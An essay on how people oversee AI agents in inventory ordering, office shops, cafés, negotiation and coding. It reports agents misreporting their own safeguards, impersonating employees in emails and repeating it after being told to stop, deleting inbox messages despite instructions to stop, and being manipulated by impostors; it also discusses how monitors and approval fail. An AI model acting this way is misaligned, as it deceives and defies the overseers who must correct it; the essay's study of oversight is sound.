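Suppose a box of work gloves earns €4 and costs €1 a week to hold, and the company starts the week with 234 boxes. If customers want 210, it earns 4 × 210 − 1 × 24 = €816. If they want 250, it sells all 234 for €936 and misses out on another €64.

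An extra box earns €4 if somebody buys it that week and costs €1 if nobody does. The company should therefore keep adding boxes until the chance of having enough stock reaches p/(p + h), which is called the critical fractile. Here it is 4/5, so the shelf should run empty in about one week in five. If weekly demand is normally distributed with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 40, and deliveries arrive immediately, the target is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean:

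Target stock = 200 + 0.84 × 40 ≈ 234

With a margin of €1, the fractile falls to 0.5 and the target to 200, while with a margin of €19, they rise to 0.95 and 266. The replenishment formula for the gloves used a safety stock of two standard deviations, which implies a fractile of about 0.977. That fractile is appropriate if a lost sale costs about 43 times as much as holding a box for a week. With longer lead times, the calculation is only a good approximation.

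### Combining the formula with a language model

Baek and colleagues used a formula of this kind that capped each order at one period's average demand plus 1.645 standard deviations. For the gloves, the cap is 266 boxes, so the normal order of 250 passes. If the forecast wrongly rises to 300 a week, the cap rises to 366, which still reduces the mistaken order of 650 to 366. The formula gives old and recent demand the same weight, and it counts an order that will never arrive as still on its way.

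The researchers combined the formula with a language model in two ways. In one, the model received the formula's recommendation and an explanation of its assumptions, then set the order. In the other, the model estimated the lead time and demand, and the formula calculated the order. The model started afresh each period, with only short notes it had written about lasting changes.

The researchers tested these methods on InventoryBench, their set of 1,320 ordering problems. Of these, 720 used artificial demand in ten patterns, such as a steady trend or a sudden jump, and 600 used weekly sales of 200 products from the clothing chain H&M. Orders arrived immediately, after four periods, or after a random delay of one to three periods, and in the random-delay problems a quarter of orders never arrived. The score is the profit divided by what the company would earn by meeting all demand with nothing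 left over, and losses count as zero. The table gives average scores with the model Gemini 3 Flash.

| Method | All problems | Fixed lead time, artificial demand | Fixed lead time, H&M demand | Random lead time, some orders lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Model decides after seeing the formula's advice | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |
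| Formula calculates from the model's estimates | 0.501 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.218 |

When deliveries were reliable, letting the model forecast and the formula calculate worked best. The model detected trends and used general knowledge, such as the fact that swimwear sells badly in November. But it also mistook random variation for real changes in demand. In one problem, demand varied randomly around 100. After a week of 145, the model forecast 145 to 150 for the next week, but demand was 115, then 89. On problems with stable demand like this one, the formula alone scored 0.802 and the model alone 0.653.

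The model also adjusted little for the critical fractile. Working alone, it had stock left over in 74% of periods when the fractile was 0.5 and in 76% when it was 0.95, while the formula's share rose from 47% to 60%. Overstocking is expensive when holding a unit costs as much as selling one earns. On problems with those costs, stable demand and a four-period lead time, the model scored 0.015 and the formula 0.519.

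When orders could be lost, letting the model make the final decision worked better. In one H&M problem, the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as in transit. The model inferred that several shipments had been lost and only 390 units were still coming, and it ordered 210.

Results with another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, were broadly similar. But GPT-5 Mini scored about 0.46 whether it worked alone or with the formula in either combination, apparently because it tended to ignore the formula's advice. A combination that works with one model may therefore not work with another.

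### The classroom experiment

In the second part of the study, 69 participants played up to three games based on H&M products: swimwear, a blazer and trousers. Each game used a different arrangement, assigned at random. Some participants didn't finish, which left 187 games. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They also ran the agent alone 100 times on each game. The agent was the version that decides after seeing the formula's advice.

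| Arrangement | Average score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 | none (always gives the same result) |
| Person decides after seeing the formula's advice | 0.466 | ±0.025 |
| Agent alone | 0.482 | ±0.007 |
| Person decides after seeing the formula's and agent's advice | 0.534 | ±0.020 |
| Agent decides, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 | ±0.018 |

Participants who made the decisions were in the loop, while those who guided the agent were on the loop because their guidance was optional. Participants who decided with the agent's advice also saw its reasons, and the agent's instructions allowed it to revise its advice in response to their feedback. This setup involves more than clicking "approve", so the result doesn't show that an approval button would work as well.

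After adjusting for differences between participants and between games, Baek and colleagues found that participants scored 0.072 higher when they decided with the agent's advice than when they guided the agent (two-sided p = 0.00012). Their scores with the agent's advice were also 0.068 higher than with the formula's advice alone (one-sided p = 0.00025). Participants with the agent's advice beat the agent alone (one-sided p = 0.000009), and those with only the formula's advice beat the formula (p = 0.0098).

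Neither the main results nor the appendices test whether guidance was better or worse than leaving the agent alone. The average was 0.464 with guidance and 0.482 without it, a difference of −0.018. If the two averages are independent, their margins of error combine to about √(0.018² + 0.007²) ≈ 0.019, so the true difference probably lies between −0.037 and +0.001. Guidance may have done some harm or made no difference, but it is unlikely to have helped much. The experiment provides good evidence that deciding was better than guiding, but much weaker evidence that guiding made the agent's results worse.

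### How people caught lost orders

In the trousers game, each order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving. The formula keeps subtracting a lost order from every later one. With the glove figures and a one-week lead time, the target stock would be about 448 boxes. If three orders of 200 were lost, the formula would still count those 600 boxes as on their way, which is more than the target, so it would never order gloves again.

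The agent could write off lost orders, but it sometimes failed to notice them, and then it tended to follow the formula. In the later periods of the game, participants who made the decisions ordered more on average than the agent recommended. Baek and colleagues attribute this to participants noticing the losses. They found weaker signs of similar human judgement in the other games, where participants departed from the agent's advice after jumps in demand and ordered fewer blazers in summer.

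Participants who guided the agent noticed lost orders too. One told it to "ignore the in-transit inventory", and others asked for more generous orders because some might never arrive. However, they could step in only every four periods, and the agent had to turn "more generous" into a number. These limits could explain much of the gap between deciding and guiding. Participants who weren't working out orders themselves may also have followed the game less closely, as the out-of-the-loop problem would predict. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed at once who set the order, how often people could act and what they could say.

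Baek and colleagues also asked whether individual players gained from working with the agent. The average could rise just because weak players copied the agent while strong players ignored it. Nobody played the same game both ways, so the researchers compared groups. Suppose 80% of people would score at most 0.5 with the better of their own play and the agent's, but only 20% of those working with the agent score that low. Then at least 60% must have done better with the agent than they or the agent would have done alone. The researchers estimated this minimum at 60.5% for swimwear, 30.2% for the blazer and 35.9% for trousers.

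The estimates for the blazer and trousers are less certain than they look. The method takes the largest gap between two groups, which can't be negative. With about 20 players in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 10 or 20 percentage points. Only the swimwear game showed a clear average gain for individuals.

### Why this team did better than most

Teams of people and AI usually do worse than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but fell 0.23 short of the better of the person or the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, as in the arrangement that did best in the inventory game.

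When people were better at the task than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. When it was classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

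In the inventory game, people with the formula (0.466) scored almost the same as the agent (0.482), so the meta-analysis predicts neither a large gain nor a large loss from pairing them. The individual games fit its pattern loosely. The agent was strong in the blazer game, where 70% of people with only the formula scored no higher, and working with it brought no clear average gain for individuals. Results in the meta-analysis also varied so widely that one successful team doesn't contradict it.

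Explanations and confidence ratings from the AI made no significant difference in the meta-analysis, so the agent's written reasons may not explain the team's success. Vaccaro and colleagues think it might work better to give the AI only the parts of a task it is clearly better at. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis had tried this, and their small gain could be due to chance. In purchasing, a buyer might judge whether a shipment is lost and leave the arithmetic to the formula.

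### Agents that run a supply chain without people

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all the human players in the Beer Game with language-model agents. The game is a teaching exercise in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each order from the next in line. Small changes in customer demand tend to grow into large swings at the factory, which is known as the bullwhip effect. The best configuration of agents cut total costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students.

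That figure somewhat overstates the agents' performance because it comes from the best of many configurations. That configuration also included shared data, whereas in the standard game only the retailer sees customer demand. Still, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article by four of the same researchers, reports that newer reasoning models beat the students even without such help.

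The agents were inconsistent, however. Across identical runs of the game, the variation in total cost ranged from 13% to 46% of the mean, depending on the model. Long and colleagues use the term "agent bullwhip" for this effect, in which an agent orders differently from one run to the next even when customer demand is the same, and the differences grow up the chain and over time. Combining several answers from the model didn't solve the problem. Further training helped more, as did a fixed budget that no order could exceed. With the budget, one model's average costs fell by 41%, but their variation fell only from 46% to 37%.

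A budget limit works even if nobody is watching, so a company could use one with either approval or guidance. But it blocks only orders that are too large, so it won't catch the agent that misses a lost shipment and orders too little. Long and colleagues didn't test a person working with the agents, so their results can't show whether a buyer would have prevented the expensive runs. Baek and colleagues compared average profits, which don't show this either.

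### How far the result carries

Students may play differently from professional buyers, although Long and colleagues cite research in which the two groups performed similarly in the Beer Game. The inventory game's conditions are a bigger concern. Participants looked after one product for a short time, while a buyer may supervise thousands for years. The experiment didn't measure fatigue or whether people who rely on the agent's advice lose the skill to question it. The game also revealed full customer demand even when stock ran out, information that shops rarely have.

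The score also leaves out the time people spend on decisions. People deciding with the agent's advice scored 0.052 higher than the agent alone. For a product whose total demand is worth €10,000 a year in profit margin, that is about €520. If each weekly order takes five minutes, the buyer spends a little over four hours a year, which is worthwhile. If the product's total demand is worth only €500 a year in margin, the same four hours earn €26.

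Baek and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with guidance also depends on the technology. They tested one form of guidance, free text every four periods, and used small, fast models from late 2025. A guide might do much better if they could set a minimum order, or if the agent alerted them when a delivery was overdue.

No replication with stronger models appears to have been published by October 2026, although InventoryBench's *Leaderboard* is open to new methods. It scores automated methods on the 1,320 problems, so a better score wouldn't show how people should work with the agent. *MerchantBench* tested eight more models in a 365-day simulation of an online shop. The best configuration ended with 27.3% of the net assets that human participants achieved on average. This suggests that long-running commercial work can still be hard for agents, but the study compared agents with people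 and didn't compare ways for them to work together.

Stronger models could change the result. An agent that reliably spots lost orders leaves people less to correct, and if it becomes clearly better than they are, Vaccaro and colleagues' findings suggest that giving people the final decision could lower profits. A stronger agent might also follow guidance more accurately, which would narrow the gap between guiding and approving.

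## Project Vend, a shop whose buyer was an AI agent

In the inventory game, the agent decided only the size of the next order. A shopkeeper also has to find suppliers, set prices and deal with customers who want a bargain. In spring 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, let an agent try all of this at a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses.

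Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, searched the web for products, decided what to stock and when to reorder, set prices and took requests from employees over Slack, a messaging platform. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, without the agent's knowledge, because its email tool could not reach real companies.

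The shop lost money at first. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a later phase with newer models, better tools and more machines in New York and London, in which weeks with a loss became rare. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and suppliers, compare offers on suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic still gave it no payment interface, so that it always had to check with a person before buying anything.

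### Which tasks needed a person

The shop combined both kinds of oversight. The table applies the do-nothing test to each task.

| Task | What the agent did | What people did | If people did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing products and suppliers | Searched and compared | Made requests, sometimes objected | The choice stood (on the loop) |
| Buying stock | Asked for the goods | Supplied them in phase one, completed the purchase in phase two | No purchase (in the loop) |
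| Setting prices | Changed them at the checkout | Sometimes objected | The new price applied (on the loop) |
| Giving discounts and credits | Granted them in chat, later with a second agent's approval | Asked for them, sometimes questioned them | The customer paid less (on the loop) |
| Making other promises, such as contracts | Negotiated in chat | Objected if they happened to read the chat | The promise stood (on the loop at best) |
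| Delivering and shelving | Asked for help | Did the work | Nothing moved (in the loop) |

A person could stop an absurd order at the purchasing step. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at technology companies' offices. At one of them, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile. The agent could see only users' names, and the impostors persuaded it to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody got one, because a person still had to complete the purchase. Human review also stopped an agent's email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offering to license algorithms for a customer who had pretended to have a million dollars.

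An order that looks normal is harder to stop. The sharpest fall in the first shop's value came from buying a lot of metal cubes. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others then asked for cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Suppose a cube costs $80 and the agent has promised it to a customer for $60. Someone who reviews only the purchase sees a cube at the market price and has no reason to refuse the order.

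In phase two, Anthropic addressed this problem by showing the agent its costs and instructing it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request. Quoted prices rose and waits grew longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes.

### Who noticed the failures

Customers noticed some of the loss-making sales. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. The agent agreed and said it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Another customer said the shop was selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get it free, but the agent kept the price. These customers understood the problem but had no "switch", in Baum and Laux's terms, and could only try to persuade the agent.

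Other failures were promises, so they never reached the purchasing step. In phase two, an engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. The agent and its manager, a second agent, proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the January price in cash. If onions had cost $0.80 a pound in January, the shop would have owed the engineer 400 × $0.15, or $60. The agents dropped the plan after another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts.

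After an employee reported shoplifting, the agent first proposed messaging the thieves, whom nobody had identified. It then offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that the agent had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum.

The impostor chief executive resulted from a vote to name the manager agent. One employee claimed that an entire part of the company had voted for a particular name, and the buying agent accepted this without evidence. It then confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that an employee had been elected to run the business. This time the project's overseers had to restore the manager agent they had appointed.

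The bystanders in the onion and hiring cases supplied a fact that the agent had failed to use, but only because they happened to read the conversation. Few purchasing departments have as many curious onlookers as the shop did. In a negotiation with a supplier, the only other reader may be the supplier, who has little reason to point out a mistake in their own favour. The number of reported failures is also a poor guide to how often an agent would fail in ordinary trading, because many began with employees deliberately testing the agent, and the reports can't include mistakes that nobody noticed.

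The agent's willingness to accept correction wasn't entirely reassuring either. It accepted what one employee told it about the onion law, but it had also accepted an election result that another employee invented. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the problems, because the agents made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

An overseer can't rely on an agent's description of its own safeguards. When an Andon Labs founder asked one agent how it placed orders on Amazon, the agent described a program that filled the shopping cart and paused for a person to click the final button, but no such program existed. Another agent invented a four-person pricing team and claimed that at least two of its members reviewed every price change.

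### A manager built on the same model

For phase two, Anthropic added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop the shopkeeper from giving away so much. Seymour Cash set sales targets, received reports and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. The number of discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved.

However, the manager refused more than 100 lenient requests but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled, which is stronger evidence of bad judgement than the approval rate, since most of the requests could have been reasonable and people also tend to approve requests too readily when they get too many. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, but a full refund costs it $10. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable despite its manager.

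Even the fall in discounts may not be the manager's doing. Anthropic also improved the shopkeeper's instructions, and employees were growing tired of haggling.

The manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they had many of the same blind spots. A second check is most useful if it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose an agent and its manager would each accept 10 out of every 100 bad deals that customers propose. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 bad deal in 100 gets past both. But if the manager accepts 8 of the 10 that the agent accepted, 8 in 100 get through, and the manager has prevented only a fifth of the losses.

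The two agents could also make each other worse. They sometimes exchanged messages all night, drifting from sales into talk of "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs found that agents used more grandiose language with each other than with customers, and that in extreme cases they stopped using their tools efficiently. The subordinate agents in that deployment never tried to overrule or bypass their manager, but their obedience doesn't prevent mistakes that the manager would also make.

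One shop is not enough evidence to conclude that no model can supervise another. Anthropic didn't try a manager built on a different model, or compare similar shops with and without one. A different model might catch more, although it could share the same weakness if its developers had also trained it to please users. Andon Labs used separate agents to monitor the shopkeepers by reading overlapping stretches of their messages and reporting obvious misbehaviour. To save money, Andon Labs didn't show these monitors everything the shopkeepers saw, so they often couldn't tell whether a statement was true. Andon Labs therefore had a reasoning model reread much longer stretches afterwards, which is useful for finding patterns but too late to stop a sale.

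A fixed rule has different weaknesses from a language model. Software that refuses any sale below cost would have blocked the cheap cubes, however persuasive the customer was. But it would not have flagged the onion contract, because spotting that problem required knowledge of the law.

### Later shops in San Francisco and Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop on a San Francisco street. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. People handled the lease and helped with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day.

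The agent also lost track of an attendance policy it had written. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months the agent only issued warnings and arranged training. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Andon Labs eventually told the agent to search its memory for its attendance rules and reconsider. It then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. If they had only reviewed the agent's recommendations, and not also watched its work, nothing would have prompted it to recommend dismissal.

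By September, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales fell far short of the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate report summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Accounts differ on how independent the agent was. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions, while *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's name, denies that engineers were running the shop behind the scenes. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored its instructions to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended.

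Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 where an AI agent bought the supplies, and the staff found out about bad purchases when they had to use them. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of how the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put its oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". They knew the kitchen, but the agent did not have to consult them before ordering.

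In May, the Associated Press reported in The Durango Herald that the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money went to one-time setup costs, so these early figures are weak evidence of whether the agent could run a café profitably.

More worryingly, the agent emailed the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a person sooner. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, someone told it to stop, and it did the same again under another employee's name. Instructions are a weak control if the agent can disregard them, and an email system that let it send messages only under its own name would have made this harder to repeat.

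### Walmart's automated negotiations

Walmart gave software narrower authority over purchasing in 2021, when it began a pilot in Canada with a chatbot from Pactum, a company that sells automated negotiation. Remko Van Hoek and three co-authors, some of them Walmart managers, described the project in Harvard Business Review in 2022. Walmart had more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for its buyers to negotiate with individually, and about a fifth had simply signed standard terms.

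People chose the suppliers and decided in advance which concessions the chatbot could trade. For example, it might offer a longer notice period for ending the contract if the supplier agreed to wait longer for payment. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that Walmart also gave the software its budgets, and that the software then closed the deals and reported the outcome. Walmart used it to buy equipment such as shopping carts, not goods it sold in its stores. A supplier who wanted something outside the limits had to keep the existing terms or deal with a human buyer.

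The results come from Walmart and Pactum, which both have an interest in presenting the project as a success. In the pilot, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of 89 suppliers and saved an average of 1.5%. After Walmart extended it to other countries, the agreement rate was 68% and the average saving about 3%. If the suppliers who agreed accounted for 68% of the spending, the saving on the whole group would be 0.68 × 3%, or about 2%. Hardly anyone had negotiated with many of these suppliers before, so this is a gain over not negotiating. The chatbot may do no better than a buyer with enough time.

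Baum and Laux count setting limits in advance as a form of on-the-loop oversight. It suited Walmart's task because the company could list the acceptable terms beforehand and a poor deal on shopping carts would do limited harm. Project Vend's AI shopkeeper could discuss anything with anyone, so a similar list would have had to cover unexpected subjects such as onion futures.

Negotiated deals are also hard to judge afterwards. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, who could not intervene once trading began. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Other versions randomly gave some people a weaker model. Across all versions, a stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12.

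Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the stronger model's deals at 4.05 and the weaker model's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker model in the other, 17 preferred their results with the stronger model and 11 with the weaker, a split that could easily be due to chance. A deal can look fair and still be worse than a better negotiator would have got, so a buyer who reviews an agent's finished deals may need other quotes for the same goods.

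### How much authority companies give purchasing agents

Independent figures on purchasing agents are scarce. The most detailed figures from 2026 come from BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting these agents. BCG surveyed more than 200 technology chiefs, procurement leaders and specialist buyers in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region about how they buy technology. Most of their companies were testing or already using agents.

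The survey distinguishes three modes. In the first, the agent only recommends. In the second, it does the work, but people approve significant decisions before they take effect. In the third, it decides and acts within limits the company has set. This third mode could be human-on-the-loop or fully autonomous, depending on whether anyone can still stop the agent's action in time. A clear majority of the companies kept a person in control, which agrees with the interviews in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, where practitioners called human-in-the-loop the default.

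The obstacles respondents named were trust in autonomous decisions (71%), security and intellectual property risks (66%), and accountability for what agents do (53%). BCG considers the models ready and the companies slow to adapt. It quotes a European retailer who complained that people still spend time validating the agents' output, which leaves efficiency "on the table". In the office shop, however, that kind of checking prevented the MacBooks from being sold for $5 each.

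Respondents reported internal benefits, such as faster work, more often than better terms from suppliers. The survey covered six uses: finding vendors, drafting requests for proposals, analysing contracts, analysing spending, monitoring risk and tracking suppliers' performance. None involves placing an order, so a company could report using agents in procurement even if its agents have never bought anything.

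## Approving an AI agent's actions

Coding agents provide the best evidence so far on how people oversee AI agents at work. They read and edit files, run commands and test the results. Programmers adopted them early. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026, although the second survey was smaller.

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests. Over time this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests may be harmless. It also doesn't show that they trust the agent, because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out,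 people may keep approving out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish.

Even an attentive user can't judge some requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about how agents handled files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of the problems. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

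Sometimes the information an approver needs isn't in the request, a problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses. A buyer who approves ten €900 orders in a day may not notice that the agent has spent €9,000 with one supplier.

AI agents also take actions faster than anyone can review them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each instruction to Claude Code set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. At ten seconds each, 100 approvals take about 17 minutes. Someone who gives five agents one instruction each would face about 50 approvals if every action needed one.

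Telling the agent when to ask is not a reliable substitute. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that a safety researcher had told to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop.

### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code users can switch on automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

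The agent also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval in 11%. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. On this reading, they have moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" and have become better at knowing when to intervene.

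Growing complacency could produce the same figures. Someone who reviews every action can reject a bad one when the agent asks for approval, so they seldom need to interrupt. With automatic approval, they can only stop an action by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people stopped fewer bad actions. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, while in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply such context or corrections in only about three turns out of 100.

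Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The most experienced users may have been different from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

To tell skilled monitoring from complacency, researchers would need to know how many mistakes the agent made and how many the user caught in time. Suppose two users each monitor an agent for 100 turns and interrupt nine of them. In each case, the agent makes a serious mistake in 12 of the 100 turns. One user catches eight of the mistakes. The other catches two and interrupts seven times because the agent is slow. The second user misses ten mistakes and the first misses four, although they interrupt equally often.

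Researchers could plant harmless errors in the agent's work and test the same people after one month and after six, on tasks of similar difficulty. They would also have to record whether each interruption came before or after the damage. Anthropic's later study found that users with more expertise in a task succeeded more often, but this doesn't settle the question, because the study did not count the errors they missed and expertise in a task is different from long experience with an agent.

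### How developers supervise their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and divided the work into small tasks. They reviewed the result afterwards.

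The users rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most never read its reasoning in progress, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One user found that redirecting the agent halfway through didn't work and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

This is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that experienced users approve automatically because they are monitoring closely. These developers gave their agents small tasks and had time to wait for the result. Twelve of the 17 also worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

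Many developers took shortcuts when they reviewed the agent's work. They assumed that it had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed its summaries. They also tended to trust it on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, which helps only if the agents make different mistakes. A few developers were stricter. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know how the code worked.

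Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can check everything. But some of these shortcuts would work less well in purchasing, because a buyer may not learn for weeks that an order was too small, whereas a developer can run a test in seconds. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to oversee because people can test and compare it before release.

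Some developers doubt that review catches everything. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that such losses are built into the way people now use agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge a request properly, a user has to remember the agent's goal, plan, progress and earlier actions. Approval fatigue makes people less likely to do this, and their skills fade while the agent does the work.

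This is Bainbridge's irony applied to AI agents, but Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate their models. If a tired user approves a confident summary without checking it, and the developer counts the approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries. Those summaries would further discourage checking, even among users who aren't tired.

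The argument is plausible, but some parts of it have stronger evidence than others. Research on pilots and accountants makes it likely that people will lose skills they stop practising. Much of the evidence about AI comes from uses other than approving an agent's actions, such as students writing with chatbots, or from users' own accounts, including a blog post and a Reddit thread. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a possibility.

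They also answer three objections, including the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Anthropic's figures show that users do adapt, but don't show whether they adapt well.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and activity logs would help, but not that they would solve the problem, as others expect. People need attention and judgement to use them, and a clearer screen can't make up for a reviewing session that is too long. They add that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances in alignment that some people think will make oversight unnecessary. Training on users' preferences might not produce these advances, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these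 make them less sceptical.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies for the developers of agents and the companies that use them. Developers could have users record their own decision before they see the agent's, group related actions for review, or limit what the agent may do without approval. Companies could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them practise without AI, and make sure the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it. Either could plant known errors to test whether reviewers still notice them.

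Two of the proposals are new and untested. One is to monitor whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other is to check whether an agent's style becomes more confident as its user tires. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance.

Yan tested limits and automated checks in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, of which 11 were part of the assigned task. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond it. One group decided on every action. In another, an AI model let eight actions through and referred ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group set rules in advance, choosing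 "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Those with the AI model's help blocked 53.9%, and those who had written rules blocked only about 40%. The rules did little by themselves because these people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

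The AI model cut the number of requests from 18 to ten and still showed people every excessive action, but they blocked no more of them. Fewer requests therefore didn't make people more careful, although 18 requests in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to cause real fatigue. No real money was involved, and some participants may have wanted the extra actions. Yan also recruited more people for the rules group after the original random assignment, which makes comparisons with that group less reliable.

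Redesigned displays have had mixed results. In the user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people missed small but important errors when they read a detailed list of the agent's steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and were more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, so a company that measured only speed and confidence would have overestimated the benefit.

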